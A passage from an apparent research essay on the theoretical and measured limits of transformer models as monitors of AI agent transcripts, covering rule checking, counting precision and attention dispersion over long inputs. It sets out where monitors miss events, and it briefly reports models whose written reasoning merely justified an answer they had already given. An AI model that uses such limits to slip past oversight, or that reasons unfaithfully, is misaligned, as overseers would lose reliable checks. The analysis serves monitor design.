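Experts disagree about how much more progress to expect soon. Fortnow wrote on November 24 that the P versus NP question, which most researchers regard as harder, remains far out of reach. A day later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that for the first time he felt a proof was not far off. He also expects surprising new algorithms. If one of them showed that TC0 and NC1 are equal, this argument about rule E would fail, but Merrill and Sabharwal's bound would still hold.

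### Parity and the type of attention

Before the TC0 bound, theorists had tested simpler models of attention on parity. Hahn's first theorem, from 2020, covers transformers in which each head reads only the highest-scoring position, or the leftmost one if several tie. Such a transformer cannot recognize parity or correctly nested brackets. A monitor faces the bracket problem if, for example, it must check that an agent closes every connection it opens and never closes one that isn't open.

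Hahn adapted a method from circuit theory, fixing some of the input symbols so that the attention heads nearly always read fixed ones. The verdict then depends on only a few of the remaining free symbols. Changing any other free symbol reverses the parity but not the verdict. Hao and colleagues later proved that every language these models recognize is in AC0.

Softmax attention can count because it takes averages, so Hahn's result for softmax is weaker. It also depends on the model's components responding smoothly to small changes. One event among $n$ then shifts an average by only about $1/n$, so as transcripts grow, two transcripts that differ by a single switch command produce almost the same output. A model could still assign them probabilities on opposite sides of one half, but it couldn't remain confident about both.

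Chiang and Cholak's transformer for parity determines whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. For each position $i$ in a string of length $n$, its position information includes $i/n$ and an alternating sign, $(-1)^i$. One layer computes $k/n$, the share of symbols that are 1, and the sign at the position where $i/n$ equals $k/n$ shows whether $k$ is odd or even. The smooth version gives the correct answer with low confidence. A second version reaches any desired confidence by rescaling the vectors with layer normalization, but it omits the small constant that normally keeps the rescaling stable. Strobl and colleagues know of no practical implementation that omits this constant.

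A model that can represent parity may still fail to learn it. Hahn and Rofin offered an explanation in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024). They proved that if a transformer's output depends on many individual input symbols, its weights lie at an isolated point among all possible settings. A small change to those weights destroys the function, and the effect gets worse as the input gets longer. Training makes many small changes, so it tends to settle on a less sensitive function that fits the same examples.

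*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports experiments on models with 275 million parameters, trained on sequences of 8 to 256 variable assignments. On problems with swaps, more sensitive sequences were harder, even for the architectures that could learn such problems at the trained lengths. The researchers then presented the training sequences in order of rising sensitivity, hoping that easier cases would prepare the models for harder ones. This helped one type of transformer slightly, and only at the trained lengths, and had a negligible effect on the other. If sensitivity is what blocks learning, reordering the examples does not seem to be enough to overcome it.

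### How precision changes the answer

The same paper places several kinds of transformer on the four levels of finite-state rules. A fixed-precision transformer uses the same number of bits for every number, regardless of input length. A mixed-precision transformer does too, except inside the attention average. Averaging hard attention is an idealization in which a head divides its weight equally among all positions tied for the highest score. Strobl and colleagues mention an argument that it realistically approximates trained transformers.

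The table shows what each kind can check at every length. For rule B it assumes a fixed list of customers.

| Attention | Precision | Finite-state rules within reach | Rules A to E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | fixed | exactly the r-trivial ones | A and B |
| Softmax | mixed | only some of the aperiodic ones | A and B, but not C |
| Softmax | logarithmic | at most the soluble ones, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | not E, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
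| Averaging hard | logarithmic | exactly the soluble ones, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | A to D, but not E if TC0 ≠ NC1 |

The paper leaves open how much of the soluble level can be computed by softmax attention with logarithmic precision. The assumption is needed only for the upper limit in the last two rows, not for the proof that averaging hard attention can compute every soluble rule.

The "not C" in the second row follows from how rules combine. Cascades of flip-flops produce every aperiodic rule, and the rules computable with mixed precision are closed under cascades. If they included the flip-flop, they would include every aperiodic rule. They don't, so they exclude the flip-flop, and the approval status in rule C is a flip-flop. Averaging helps with counting but can interfere when only the latest notice matters. By contrast, a model whose heads read only the latest of the top-scoring positions recognizes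 exactly the aperiodic sets, according to Strobl and colleagues, so it can check rule C but not rule D.

The proof for averaging hard attention builds each basic unit from a few layers and stacks them, so we can count the layers a rule would take. Rule C needs two layers. In the first, a head finds the latest status notice by scoring status notices above everything else and adding a small bonus that grows with position. The second checks whether any email went out under the wrong status. The bonus must distinguish all positions, so the precision has to grow with the transcript's length.

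Rule D takes nine layers. Eight count the switch commands modulo two, and the last checks for writes made while logging was off. The version of rule E with four accounts breaks down into three cycles of length two and one of length three. Each cycle takes eight layers, so following the label takes 32, whether the session has 40 swaps or 40,000. These layer counts are for one construction, and others may need fewer.

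A rule at a low level can still need many layers. With fixed-precision softmax, the same method uses one layer for each latch, so the cap of 50 refunds would take 51 layers and a cap of 5,000 would take 5,001. Conversely, a rule that tracks a separate total for each of an unlimited number of customers is not finite-state, but TC0 circuits can compute the totals because they can add.

The first row also depends on how the model rounds. Suppose the largest number the model can store is 100 and anything larger is an error. Then $1 + (100 - 100)$ gives 1, but $(1 + 100) - 100$ gives an error, so the order of addition matters. According to the paper, fixed-precision softmax can recognize some aperiodic sets beyond the r-trivial level if the model adds floating-point numbers from left to right. Two monitors with identical weights could therefore differ in which rules they can check if their hardware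 adds numbers in a different order. Other variants of attention each recognize a somewhat different part of the aperiodic level.

Under any of these conventions, a fixed-precision softmax transformer cannot compute anything beyond the aperiodic level, and it cannot check rule D on transcripts of every length. A real monitor also has a fixed number of bits, but it might still check rule D on every transcript that fits in its context window. Twenty bits are enough to number 600,000 tokens, so logarithmic precision can describe such a monitor better than fixed precision does up to that length.

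### What remains when transcripts are finite

The limit on rule E also does not rule out a transformer that is right about every transcript up to some maximum length. The question is how large or deep that transformer has to be.

A model can't memorize the answers, because there are ten possible swaps between five accounts and so $10^{4000}$ possible sessions of 4,000 swaps. It could instead use the rounds of pairwise combination. In the first round, each position combines its own swap with the previous one. In the second, it combines the result with the result from two positions back, in the third from four back, and so on. Twelve rounds cover 4,000 swaps, and 22 would cover 4 million. If a round takes only a few layers, a model with several dozen layers is deep enough for the 4,000-call session. The theorem doesn't show that current models are too shallow for rule E at realistic lengths.

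The relevant length here is the number of swaps. If an agent makes 4,000 calls and only 12 are swaps, a transformer could find those 12 and apply them one after another.

The theorem implies that any given model of fixed depth is wrong on some sufficiently long transcript. Making the model wider as transcripts get longer helps only if the width grows faster than every fixed power of the length. This second claim requires the separation to hold even for circuit families without the regularity described above. For soluble rules, the model needs to grow much less with length. Strobl and colleagues describe a result by Liu and colleagues (2023) in which a transformer follows such a rule up to a chosen length with a number of weights that does not depend on that length. Its feedforward networks use sine functions, which repeat at regular intervals and so can turn a count directly into a remainder.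 The values of the weights depend on the chosen length, so the model may be wrong on longer transcripts.

The theorem alone would allow the errors on rule E to be extremely rare. For rearrangements, however, hard sequences cannot be much rarer than easy ones. Take any sequence $g_1, \dots, g_n$ and insert random rearrangements $r_1, \dots, r_n$ as follows:

$$
(g_1 r_1)(r_1^{-1} g_2 r_2) \cdots (r_{n-1}^{-1} g_n r_n) = g_1 g_2 \cdots g_n\, r_n .
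$$

The terms in brackets are completely random, but undoing $r_n$ at the end gives the answer for the original sequence. If a circuit gave the right answer for 60% of random sequences, we could therefore solve any sequence by scrambling it many times, running the circuit on each version, and taking the most common answer. *Ceiling of a Task* derives a limit of this kind on the success rate for random sequences from the alternating group $A_5$. The derivation assumes that constant-depth circuits fail at every sufficiently large length, which is more than the separation of TC0 from NC1 implies. It gives no figure for "sufficiently large", and an agent's swaps are unlikely to be random.

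In the training experiments, transformers with 275 million parameters did not fully learn the problems with swaps, even at the lengths they had trained on, where pairwise combination would need at most eight rounds. The reported failures on the soluble problems, which are about as sensitive, occurred only beyond those lengths. These results match the theory's prediction that swaps are harder. But the theorem describes how difficulty grows with length and does not require a model to fail at 256 assignments, so the cause may lie in how these models learn.

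## Counting events and adding up totals

The circuit limit that probably prevents a transformer from checking rule E does not affect rule B, which caps refunds at 50 in total and $10,000 per customer. But a transformer has to count using attention, which produces averages, and it stores the results with limited precision.

### From averages to counts

Suppose earlier layers have marked each of the $n$ events in a session with a 1 if it is a refund and a 0 if it is not. A head that gives every event the same weight averages these marks. With $c$ refunds, its output is

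$$
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i = \frac{c}{n},
$$

where $x_i$ is the mark on event $i$. For 50 refunds among 4,000 calls this is 0.0125, but 5 refunds among 400 calls give 0.0125 too. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, point out that a transformer without position information gives the same output for a sequence and for the same sequence written twice, although every count has doubled. Such a model can compute a share, but it needs some measure of length to turn the share into a count.

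The first token can supply that measure. If only the first token carries a certain mark, a head that averages this mark over the same $n$ positions outputs $1/n$. The session has more than 50 refunds exactly when

$$
\frac{c}{n} > 50 \cdot \frac{1}{n},
$$

and a feedforward network can check this by subtracting one side from the other. It never has to work out $c$.

Reporting the count itself is harder because the model has to divide. Yehudai and colleagues study a head that attends only to events matching the latest one. If there are $c$ of them, each gets a weight of $1/c$, and the feedforward network must turn $1/c$ back into $c$. A standard feedforward network approximates this curve with straight pieces, using roughly one unit per piece. About $\sqrt{n}$ pieces are enough, or 63 for counts up to 4,000, and large models have feedforward networks with thousands of units. The paper's estimate,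 a fixed fraction of $n$, is too high. Its proof assumes that no straight line can follow the curve across four neighboring counts with errors below one half, but a line fits the counts from 97 to 100 to within about 0.02.

### What rounding does to a count

Many models store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Neighboring values in this format are 0.4 to 0.8 percent apart. In 4,000 calls, going from 50 refunds to 51 raises the share of refunds by 2 percent, from 0.0125 to 0.01275, which is about four steps of the format. Going from 2,000 to 2,001 raises it by only 0.05 percent, from 0.5 to 0.50025, and the next value the format can store above 0.5 is about 0.504. Every count from 1,997 to 2,007 rounds to 0.5.

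In a session of 4,000 calls, each count up to about 250 has its own stored value, so the format is precise enough for a cap of 50 refunds but not for a cap of 2,000. It is also too coarse for the $10,000 limit. Over 4,000 calls, $10,000 averages $2.50 per call. Every total from $9,969 to $10,031 rounds to that average, so a customer could receive $31 too much without the stored number changing.

Each layer adds its output to its input vector, so precision also depends on the values already in that vector. If the entry that receives the share of refunds already holds a 1, the sums for 50 and 51 refunds are 1.0125 and 1.01275, and both round to 1.015625.

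A model can avoid these losses by spreading the count across more numbers. Twenty heads could each cover 200 of the 4,000 calls and write their shares to separate entries, where every possible count from 0 to 200 has its own value. Later layers would then have to keep the total in two entries, for example the hundreds in one and the remainder in the other. It is simpler to hold the numbers in a 32-bit format, which keeps 24 binary digits and can represent every whole number up to about 16.8 million. If the hardware calculates the average in 32 bits but stores it in bfloat16, the precision is lost when the average is stored.

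### A separate count for each customer

To check the limit per customer, the model has to track each customer separately. Yehudai and colleagues describe the difficulty in terms of three quantities: the number of entries in each vector ($d$), the number of different items that can occur ($m$), and the sequence length ($n$). For rule B, the items are customers.

If $d$ is at least $m$, each customer can have its own entry in the vector. A refund to customer 7 then puts a 1 in entry 7 and zeros everywhere else. One head with equal weights averages these vectors into a histogram of each customer's share of the refunds, and a feedforward network can read off any entry. This works for transcripts of any length if the numbers are precise enough.

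If there are more customers than entries, some customers' vectors must overlap, and refunds to one of them show up in the count for another. For vectors of length one and at least $2d$ customers, at least one pair overlaps by

$$
\frac{1}{\sqrt{2d-1}}
$$

or more. With 5,000 entries and 10,000 customers this is 1 percent. If one customer in the pair has 3,000 events, the other's count is off by about 30.

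The head that attends only to matching events avoids most of this interference because it handles one customer at a time. Matching events must score high enough to outweigh all the others combined. By the paper's formula, a matching score of about 10 keeps the error in the count below one half in a session of 4,000 events where no two customers overlap by more than 0.1.

The same kind of head can check the $10,000 limit. At each refund, it attends equally to the first token and to all refunds so far to the same customer. If there are $c$ such refunds, totaling $S$ dollars, the head can output $S/(c+1)$ and $1/(c+1)$. The customer is over the limit when the first number is more than 10,000 times the second, and checking this again requires only a subtraction. A head in the next layer can then look for any refund at which a customer was over the limit. The number of layers does not depend on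 the number of customers.

Yehudai and colleagues also prove a limit for models of any depth. To find how often the most frequent item occurs, a model must be sensitive to small changes in its input vectors, and the required sensitivity grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{n} \cdot m^{1/d}$. They conclude that large vocabularies require weights so large that the solution is practically unlearnable. At realistic sizes, however, the vocabulary factor $m^{1/d}$ is close to 1. It is about 1.002 for $m = 10{,}000$ customers and vectors with $d = 5{,}000$ entries, so the theorem gives little reason to expect trouble as soon as $m$ exceeds $d$.

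Their experiments are better evidence of a practical problem. They trained small transformers with vectors of 16, 32 or 64 entries to count up to 512 different items in sequences of 50 to 200. Errors grew with the number of different items until the models did no better than guessing $n/m$ for every item. Longer vectors, more layers and more heads delayed the decline but did not prevent it. The paper's abstract describes a strict drop at $d = m$, but its results section describes a steady decline.

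They also gave four language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters lists of 5 to 30 numbers and asked how often one number occurred. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Errors grew with list length in all four, and grew faster in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 than in Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, whose training data contained more code, mathematics or synthetic logic problems. Crowded vectors are unlikely to explain the errors, because each list had at most eight different numbers, and rounding is unlikely to matter at such small counts. The models had probably not learned a reliable way to count.

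### Which customer received the most refunds

The attention head at the end of the transcript can look up one customer's refunds, but to find the customer with the most refunds it would have to compare all the customers. Yehudai and colleagues use communication complexity to prove a limit on how well a single layer can do this. Communication complexity measures how many bits two people must exchange to answer a question when each has only part of the input.

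Suppose Alice has the first half of the transcript and Bob has the second. Each half contains $k$ refunds, all to different customers. If a customer appears in both halves, the highest number of refunds to any one customer is two. Otherwise, it is one. To find the highest number, Alice and Bob must therefore determine whether their lists of customers overlap. In the worst case, any method that is always right requires them to exchange at least $k$ bits, because any customer on Alice's list could also be on Bob's.

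A one-layer transformer that could answer the question would give Alice and Bob a method with the following steps:

1. Alice adds up the exponentials of the attention scores in her half, for each head, and sends Bob the sums.
2. Bob adds the sums from his half and sends back the totals, which are the denominators of the softmax.
3. Alice computes her half's contribution to each head's weighted average and sends it to Bob.
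4. Bob adds his own contribution and runs the feedforward network.

Almost all the communication is in Alice's last message, which takes $dhp$ bits if there are $h$ heads that each output $d$ numbers of $p$ bits. So $dhp$ must be at least some fixed fraction of the number of refunds or of possible customers, whichever is smaller. A bigger feedforward network doesn't help, because Bob runs it alone. If the transformer names the top customer instead of giving the number of refunds, Alice and Bob can check that customer's refunds with a few more bits, so essentially the same bound applies.

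Alice's message serves the same purpose as the note that a sequential monitor carries from one part of a transcript to the next, and it can't be much shorter. But the bound is loose for real models. If all the heads together output 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each, the message has 80,000 bits, and the argument rules out a correct one-layer model only for sessions with more than about 160,000 refunds.

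The argument also fails for two or more layers, because the second layer can read a separate vector at every position. The paper mentions a two-layer solution in which the first layer computes each item's count and a head in the second layer attends to the largest. That head could retrieve the customer's name at the same time.

### How far current models can count

In May 2026, Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a minimal probe of language model reliability*, tested 126 model variants on sequences such as "a, a, a, a". Their measure, Stable Counting Capacity, is the greatest length at which a model still counts reliably. The test begins around a length of $L = 32$, with sixteen sequences of random lengths between $0.8L$ and $1.2L$. If $x_k$ is a true count and $\hat{x}_k$ the model's answer, the average relative error is

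$$
\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \frac{|\hat{x}_k - x_k|}{L}.
$$

A model with an error below 5 percent is then tested on longer sequences. After a failure, the test searches for the model's limit between the longest length it passed and the shortest it failed. The 5 percent tolerance is loose for a monitor, because a model could pass at a length of 50 with an average error of more than two items.

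A revised and retitled version, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026), accepts only exact answers as correct. It tests lengths one at a time, starting from 1, and finds the point where most answers change from right to wrong. Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items. Claude Opus 4 with reasoning switched on had the highest, at 627. Every limit the test could determine was well below the maximum length of 3,000.

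All the models in the table have context windows of about a million tokens.

| Model | Items counted, reasoning off | Items counted, reasoning on |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 445 | 404 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100 | 102 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |

Two measurements of the same model can differ by 20 to 30 percent, so most differences between the two columns mean little. The differences between models are much larger, and newer models are not always better. GPT-4, with a context window of 8,000 tokens, counted to 46. GPT-5.6 Sol, with a window about 130 times as large, counted about twice as high. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 352. The catalogue does not include Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, the models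 that solved all of Lee's long swap documents.

Accuracy drops suddenly, typically from above 80 percent to below 20 percent over a range about a tenth as long as the model's capacity. Past capacity, many wrong answers are round numbers, and others are off by a fixed round amount. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors past capacity, and its last digit was usually right.

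Rounding like bfloat16's would produce a different pattern, in which the model would confuse a count near 350 with nearby numbers and the errors would grow gradually. How high a model can count also depends on details that should not matter to an abstract counter. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when commas separated the letters but only to 19 when section signs did. The limit seems to come from how the models learned to handle repeated text, although these tests don't identify the cause.

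Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, even though reasoning used a median of 224 times as many output tokens. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. Of 697 wrong answers with written reasoning, 434 did not follow from the visible work. Some models named a number first and then wrote checks that agreed with it.

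### Evidence from inside the models

The May paper examined the internal vectors of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model that made its first mistake at 27 items. Up to that point, the vectors' position along one direction rose steadily with the count. After that, this pattern no longer held, and the model began to give the same few answers, such as 60 and later 100.

Dai and Fan then inserted vectors from runs with other counts into a run with ten items. Replacing the vectors of the repeated letters changed the answer most in the middle of the network, around layer 31 of 62. Replacing only the vector at the last position had an effect only in late layers, around layer 51. This suggests that the model builds up a count along the sequence and later moves it to the position where it writes the answer. A single average at the end of the transcript therefore doesn't fully describe how this model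 counts, though the experiment does not rule out averaging at each letter.

When the researchers shifted the last vector in a failed run to the position for the true count, the model did not reliably correct its answer. The direction they had found is evidently only part of how the model represents a count.

The first version of the paper concluded that information about the count disappears at the limit. The revised version, which examines six other open-weight models, changes that conclusion. Past the limit, a simple linear formula applied to the early layers still gave higher values for higher counts, though in five of the models the values rose only 0.3 to 0.5 times as fast as they did below the limit. At the last layer, the formula's values fell as the true count rose. Some information about the count therefore survives in the early layers but does not reach the answer.

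### From repeated letters to tool calls

Identical letters are unusually hard to count with written reasoning, because a model can write "30 so far" but nothing in the text shows which letter was the thirtieth. Refund calls, by contrast, have order numbers, amounts and times that a model can cite as it goes. Dai and Fan tested this difference with lists of amounts to add to or subtract from a starting value. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 5 was right on lists of up to 320 amounts, the longest they tried, although it could count only 89 letters. GPT-5.6 Terra, which counted to 115, was right on 95 percent of lists of up to the same length. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost track at 276 amounts, below its counting limit of 352.

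Counting identical letters may be easier than the task a monitor that answers immediately would face with a real transcript. A transcript mixes refunds with other calls, and when the six open-weight models had to count one item among others, they were right only 10 to 48 percent of the time, at counts they handled well when all the items were the same. A monitor also has to recognize which calls are refunds, whereas the letters need no interpretation. The original test most closely resembles a transcript in which the agent is stuck in a loop, sending the same command.

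Rule B is easier than the test in one respect, because the monitor only has to determine whether the count is above 50. A model that answers 100 when there were 200 refunds has miscounted badly but still gives the right verdict. Errors of a fixed size are more dangerous near a high cap. With a cap of 300, a monitor that undercounts by 100 would report 290 for a session with 390 refunds and miss the breach.

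### Classifying items and then counting them

*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests a task much closer to monitoring. In the synthetic half of the benchmark, a model reads a long list of short texts, such as app reviews or news items, each with a date and a user number. It must sort the texts into categories and answer questions about the totals. Some questions cover all the texts, while others cover particular users or changes after a certain date. A monitor checking refunds per customer, or since the latest policy change, faces the same kind of question.

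Each item is easy to classify on its own. The researchers removed every item that two modest models both misclassified, less than 1 percent of each dataset. A numerical answer that is off by $e$ earns $0.75^{e}$ points, so an error of five earns about 0.24. The table gives scores out of 100 by input length. At 128,000 tokens, a list holds roughly 300 to 2,700 items, depending on the dataset.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
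|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 71.0 | 47.8 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 are the newest large models in these results, and Google and OpenAI have since released several more. The scores show how performance fell with length in that generation, and today's best models may do better.

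Some of the decline comes from missing answers. On inputs of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing for 45 percent of the questions because its reasoning exceeded the output limit. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32 percent of the questions at that length and got 52.8 percent of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83 percent and got 44.5 percent of those right. Operators can spot missing answers more easily than wrong counts, which look the same as correct ones.

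To find out which part of the task was difficult, Bertsch and colleagues gave four models the same lists with the correct category printed beside every item. This raised scores by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gains were not consistently larger for longer lists. Misclassified items therefore account for little of the decline. The models had trouble finding and adding up the relevant items, which a short program could have done exactly from the printed categories.

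The other half of the benchmark uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, a storytelling game in which players roll dice to decide what happens. Fans had counted the dice rolls and spells in each episode by hand. As in an agent's transcript, the events are scattered through long stretches of other text, and people sometimes mention the same event twice or take it back. Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.7 on single episodes of about 55,000 tokens and 54.1 on three episodes together.

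The researchers also built a system around GPT-5 that could search these transcripts and run code. On single episodes, it scored 16 points lower than GPT-5 reading the whole text. If the search misses a few dice rolls, the total is wrong even when the code correctly adds up the ones it found.

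## Noticing one decisive event in a long transcript

Checking Rule A (never delete the production database) requires no counting or state tracking. Yet language models miss a single dangerous action more often when a lot of harmless text surrounds it. The softmax may be part of the cause. The attention weights in a head sum to one, so every token added to the transcript takes some weight from the others.

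### How thinly attention can spread

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, worked out how much weight a single token can keep as the input grows. Suppose that all the scores in a head lie between a lowest value $m$ and a highest value $M$, and write $\delta = M - m$ for their spread. A token's own exponential is at most $e^M$, and each of the $n$ tokens adds at least $e^m$ to the denominator. The weight of token $k$ therefore satisfies

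$$
\alpha_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} e^{s_l}} \;\le\; \frac{e^{M}}{n\,e^{m}} = \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}.
$$

Swapping $M$ and $m$ gives a lower bound of $e^{-\delta}/n$. If the spread stays fixed as $n$ grows, every weight shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and the head gets closer to a plain average of its inputs, an effect called attention dispersion.

The spread cannot keep growing to make up for the extra tokens. A model has a finite vocabulary, so the vectors that enter the first layer are bounded. A feedforward network is a continuous function, so it turns bounded vectors into bounded vectors. Attention averages its value vectors, so its output stays within their range. The same reasoning applies at each layer, so every head has a maximum spread that does not depend on the transcript's length. For any threshold above zero, once the transcript is long enough, no head that attends to the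 whole input gives any token more than that share of its weight.

How soon this matters depends on the size of $\delta$. Veličković and colleagues measured it in two small Google models as they read a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In Gemma 2B the average over all heads was 5.7. At $n = 800{,}000$ the ceiling is then

$$
\frac{e^{5.7}}{800{,}000} \approx \frac{299}{800{,}000} \approx 0.04\%.
$$

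The largest spread in the same model was 14.8. Since $e^{14.8}$ is about 2.7 million, the formula gives an upper bound of more than 300 percent on the weight. Weights cannot exceed 100 percent, so the bound adds no restriction at this spread.

A slightly more careful calculation always gives a maximum weight below 100 percent. A token reaches this maximum when it has the highest score and all the others have the lowest, and its weight is then $e^{\delta}/(e^{\delta} + n - 1)$.

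| Spread of scores | Highest possible weight, 4,000 tokens | Highest possible weight, 800,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5.7 (Gemma 2B, average) | 7% | 0.04% |
| 14.8 (Gemma 2B, largest) | 99.9% | 77% |
| 32.7 (Gemma 7B, largest) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

To be able to put half its weight on one token among 800,000, a head needs a spread of about 13.6.

### From a small weight to a missed event

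The theorem gives reason to worry about long inputs, but it does not prove that a monitor will fail on a transcript of any particular length. A model may need only one head whose attention stays sharp to check rule A, and the average over all heads includes many whose function doesn't require concentrated attention. The measurements also come from small models and a short file, and larger models, or the same models on other text, may have wider spreads. However, the table describes the best case. In a real session, many harmless tokens, such as those in queries to the same database, resemble a deletion command and will score well above the minimum.

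The relevant event is also longer than one token. At a spread of 5.7, the 150 tokens of a typical call could together receive about 5 percent of the weight if they all had the highest score, compared with 0.04 percent for one token.

A head can preserve information about an event even when it gives that event a tiny weight. If a head averages marks over 800,000 tokens, as it would to count refunds, a single deletion marked 1 contributes 0.00000125, which bfloat16 can store and a later layer can use. The deletion can be lost, however, when other tokens contribute to the same entry of the vector. If each harmless token adds a thousandth of what the deletion adds, and these contributions don't cancel out, their total is about 800 times the deletion's contribution.

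Rounding makes large counts inexact, but it can help here. When a score is roughly 90 or more below the highest one, bfloat16 rounds its exponential to zero. A head that scored all the irrelevant tokens that far below the highest score would give them no weight, however many there were. A fixed-precision transformer could check rule A at every length this way, but the score spreads measured in the Gemma models are far too small.

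In a small experiment, Veličković and colleagues trained a model with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6 percent of the time on sets of 16, 70.1 percent on sets of 512 and 12.4 percent on sets of 16,384. The head's attention weights became more even as the sets grew. A language model has many heads and trains on far longer inputs, so these figures illustrate this mechanism but do not predict how often a monitor would miss a deletion.

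### Remedies inside attention

The softmax can first divide every score by a number called the temperature. Halving the temperature doubles the effective spread, and for a spread of 5.7 this raises the ceiling at 800,000 tokens from 0.04 percent to about 10 percent. But a very low temperature makes the head pick the highest-scoring token, which is more often the wrong one in long inputs. Veličković and colleagues therefore adjusted the temperature according to how dispersed a head's attention already was. Accuracy rose from 53.8 to 57.7 percent on sets of 1,024 items, and from 12.4 to 14.0 percent on sets of 16,384. They call the method ad hoc and say that their theorem still applies to it.

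Another remedy is to multiply the scores by $s \log n$, where $s$ is a constant that the model can learn. Suppose the decisive token's original score is $\Delta$ higher than that of a typical token. After scaling, its lead is $s\Delta \log n$, so its exponential is $n^{s\Delta}$ times as large as a typical one, and its weight is about

$$
\frac{n^{s\Delta}}{n^{s\Delta} + n} = \frac{1}{1 + n^{\,1 - s\Delta}}.
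$$

If $s\Delta$ is greater than 1, this weight rises with the length of the transcript. With $s = 0.43$ and a lead of $\Delta = 3$, it is about 98 percent at 800,000 tokens, whereas the ordinary softmax would give the same token 0.0025 percent. The theorem doesn't apply because the spread now grows with $n$. The calculation assumes that no harmless token has a score close to the decisive one's.

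Sparse attention goes further and gives most tokens no weight. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, replaced the softmax with a function called entmax. In its simplest version, the weight of a token with score $z_i$ is

$$
\max(0,\; z_i - \tau),
$$

where the head chooses the threshold $\tau$ so that the weights sum to one. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1 and the weights are 1, 0 and 0. Another 800,000 tokens with a score of 0 would leave these weights unchanged. Under the softmax they would reduce the first token's weight from 67 percent to less than a thousandth of one percent.

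A head that ignores most tokens is poorly suited to counting refunds, which requires attending to many tokens at once. The researchers therefore let each head learn how its sparsity should change with length. After training on sequences of 64 tokens, their model was 95.3 percent accurate at 65,000 tokens, about 1,000 times the training length, on an artificial task that required recalling which values belonged to which keys. In ordinary language modeling, the method improved retrieval at only eight times the training length.

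All these remedies change the model itself. A company that uses someone else's model as a monitor through an online service cannot apply them.

### Finding one document in a million tokens

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured dispersion in a task that resembles the search for one decisive event. A model with 0.6 billion parameters received a question and up to 10,000 documents (about a million tokens), and had to output the code number of the document that best answered it. Its training examples contained only 256 documents each.

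The table shows results on MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions. "Share of output" is the size of the right document's contribution to one late layer's attention output, relative to the size of the whole output. In the shortlist version, the model's attention scores partway through its layers are used to choose 256 documents, and later layers attend only to these. The last column shows results for a conventional retriever, built from the same base model, that compares the question with each document separately.

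| Documents | Model, correct | Share of output | With shortlist, correct | Separate comparison, correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 95.8% | 0.91 | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 75.2% | 0.74 | 74.5% | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 0.19 | 50.7% | 52.8% |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 0.06 | 38.2% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.01 | 18.8% | 20.2% |

The layer's total output shrank by only 36 percent between the smallest and largest sets, so later layers still received a vector of roughly the usual size, but nearly all of it came from the wrong documents. As the sets grew, individual heads could at first still locate the right document. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in this layer ranked it first for 33 percent of the questions, although the model answered only 18.8 percent correctly. With 10,000 documents, at least one head ranked it first for only 8 percent of the questions.

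Dispersion could explain only part of the decline. The conventional retriever has no softmax across documents, and its accuracy still fell from 95.5 to 20.2 percent. The researchers had added wrong documents that closely resembled the right ones, with more of them in the larger sets. The part dispersion could explain is the gap between the retriever's 20.2 percent and the model's 0.2 percent, which the shortlist almost closed. The contrast is clearer on HotpotQA, another set of questions. With 10,000 documents, the retriever was right 79.5 percent of the time, the model 0.5 percent, and the model with a shortlist 78.5 percent.

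Scaling the scores with the logarithm of the number of documents raised accuracy on the largest MS MARCO set from 0.2 to about 17 percent, though the right document still received only 1.9 percent of the attention weight in that layer. Adding a learned constant to the softmax denominator, which allows a head's attention weights to sum to less than one when no item stands out, raised accuracy only to 2.5 percent.

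Gollapudi and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, without special training. Its score fell from 95.0 to 16.2 percent as the number of documents rose from 500 to 10,000. The retriever's decline was almost as large, so similar documents may explain most of the drop. A log can pose the same problem for rule A if it contains thousands of deletions of temporary files and one deletion of the production database.

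### Monitors on long coding sessions

In *Classifier Context Rot* (May 2026), Martin and Roger tested language models as monitors on transcripts as long as those coding agents now produce. Such transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier monitoring benchmarks rarely included any above 100,000.

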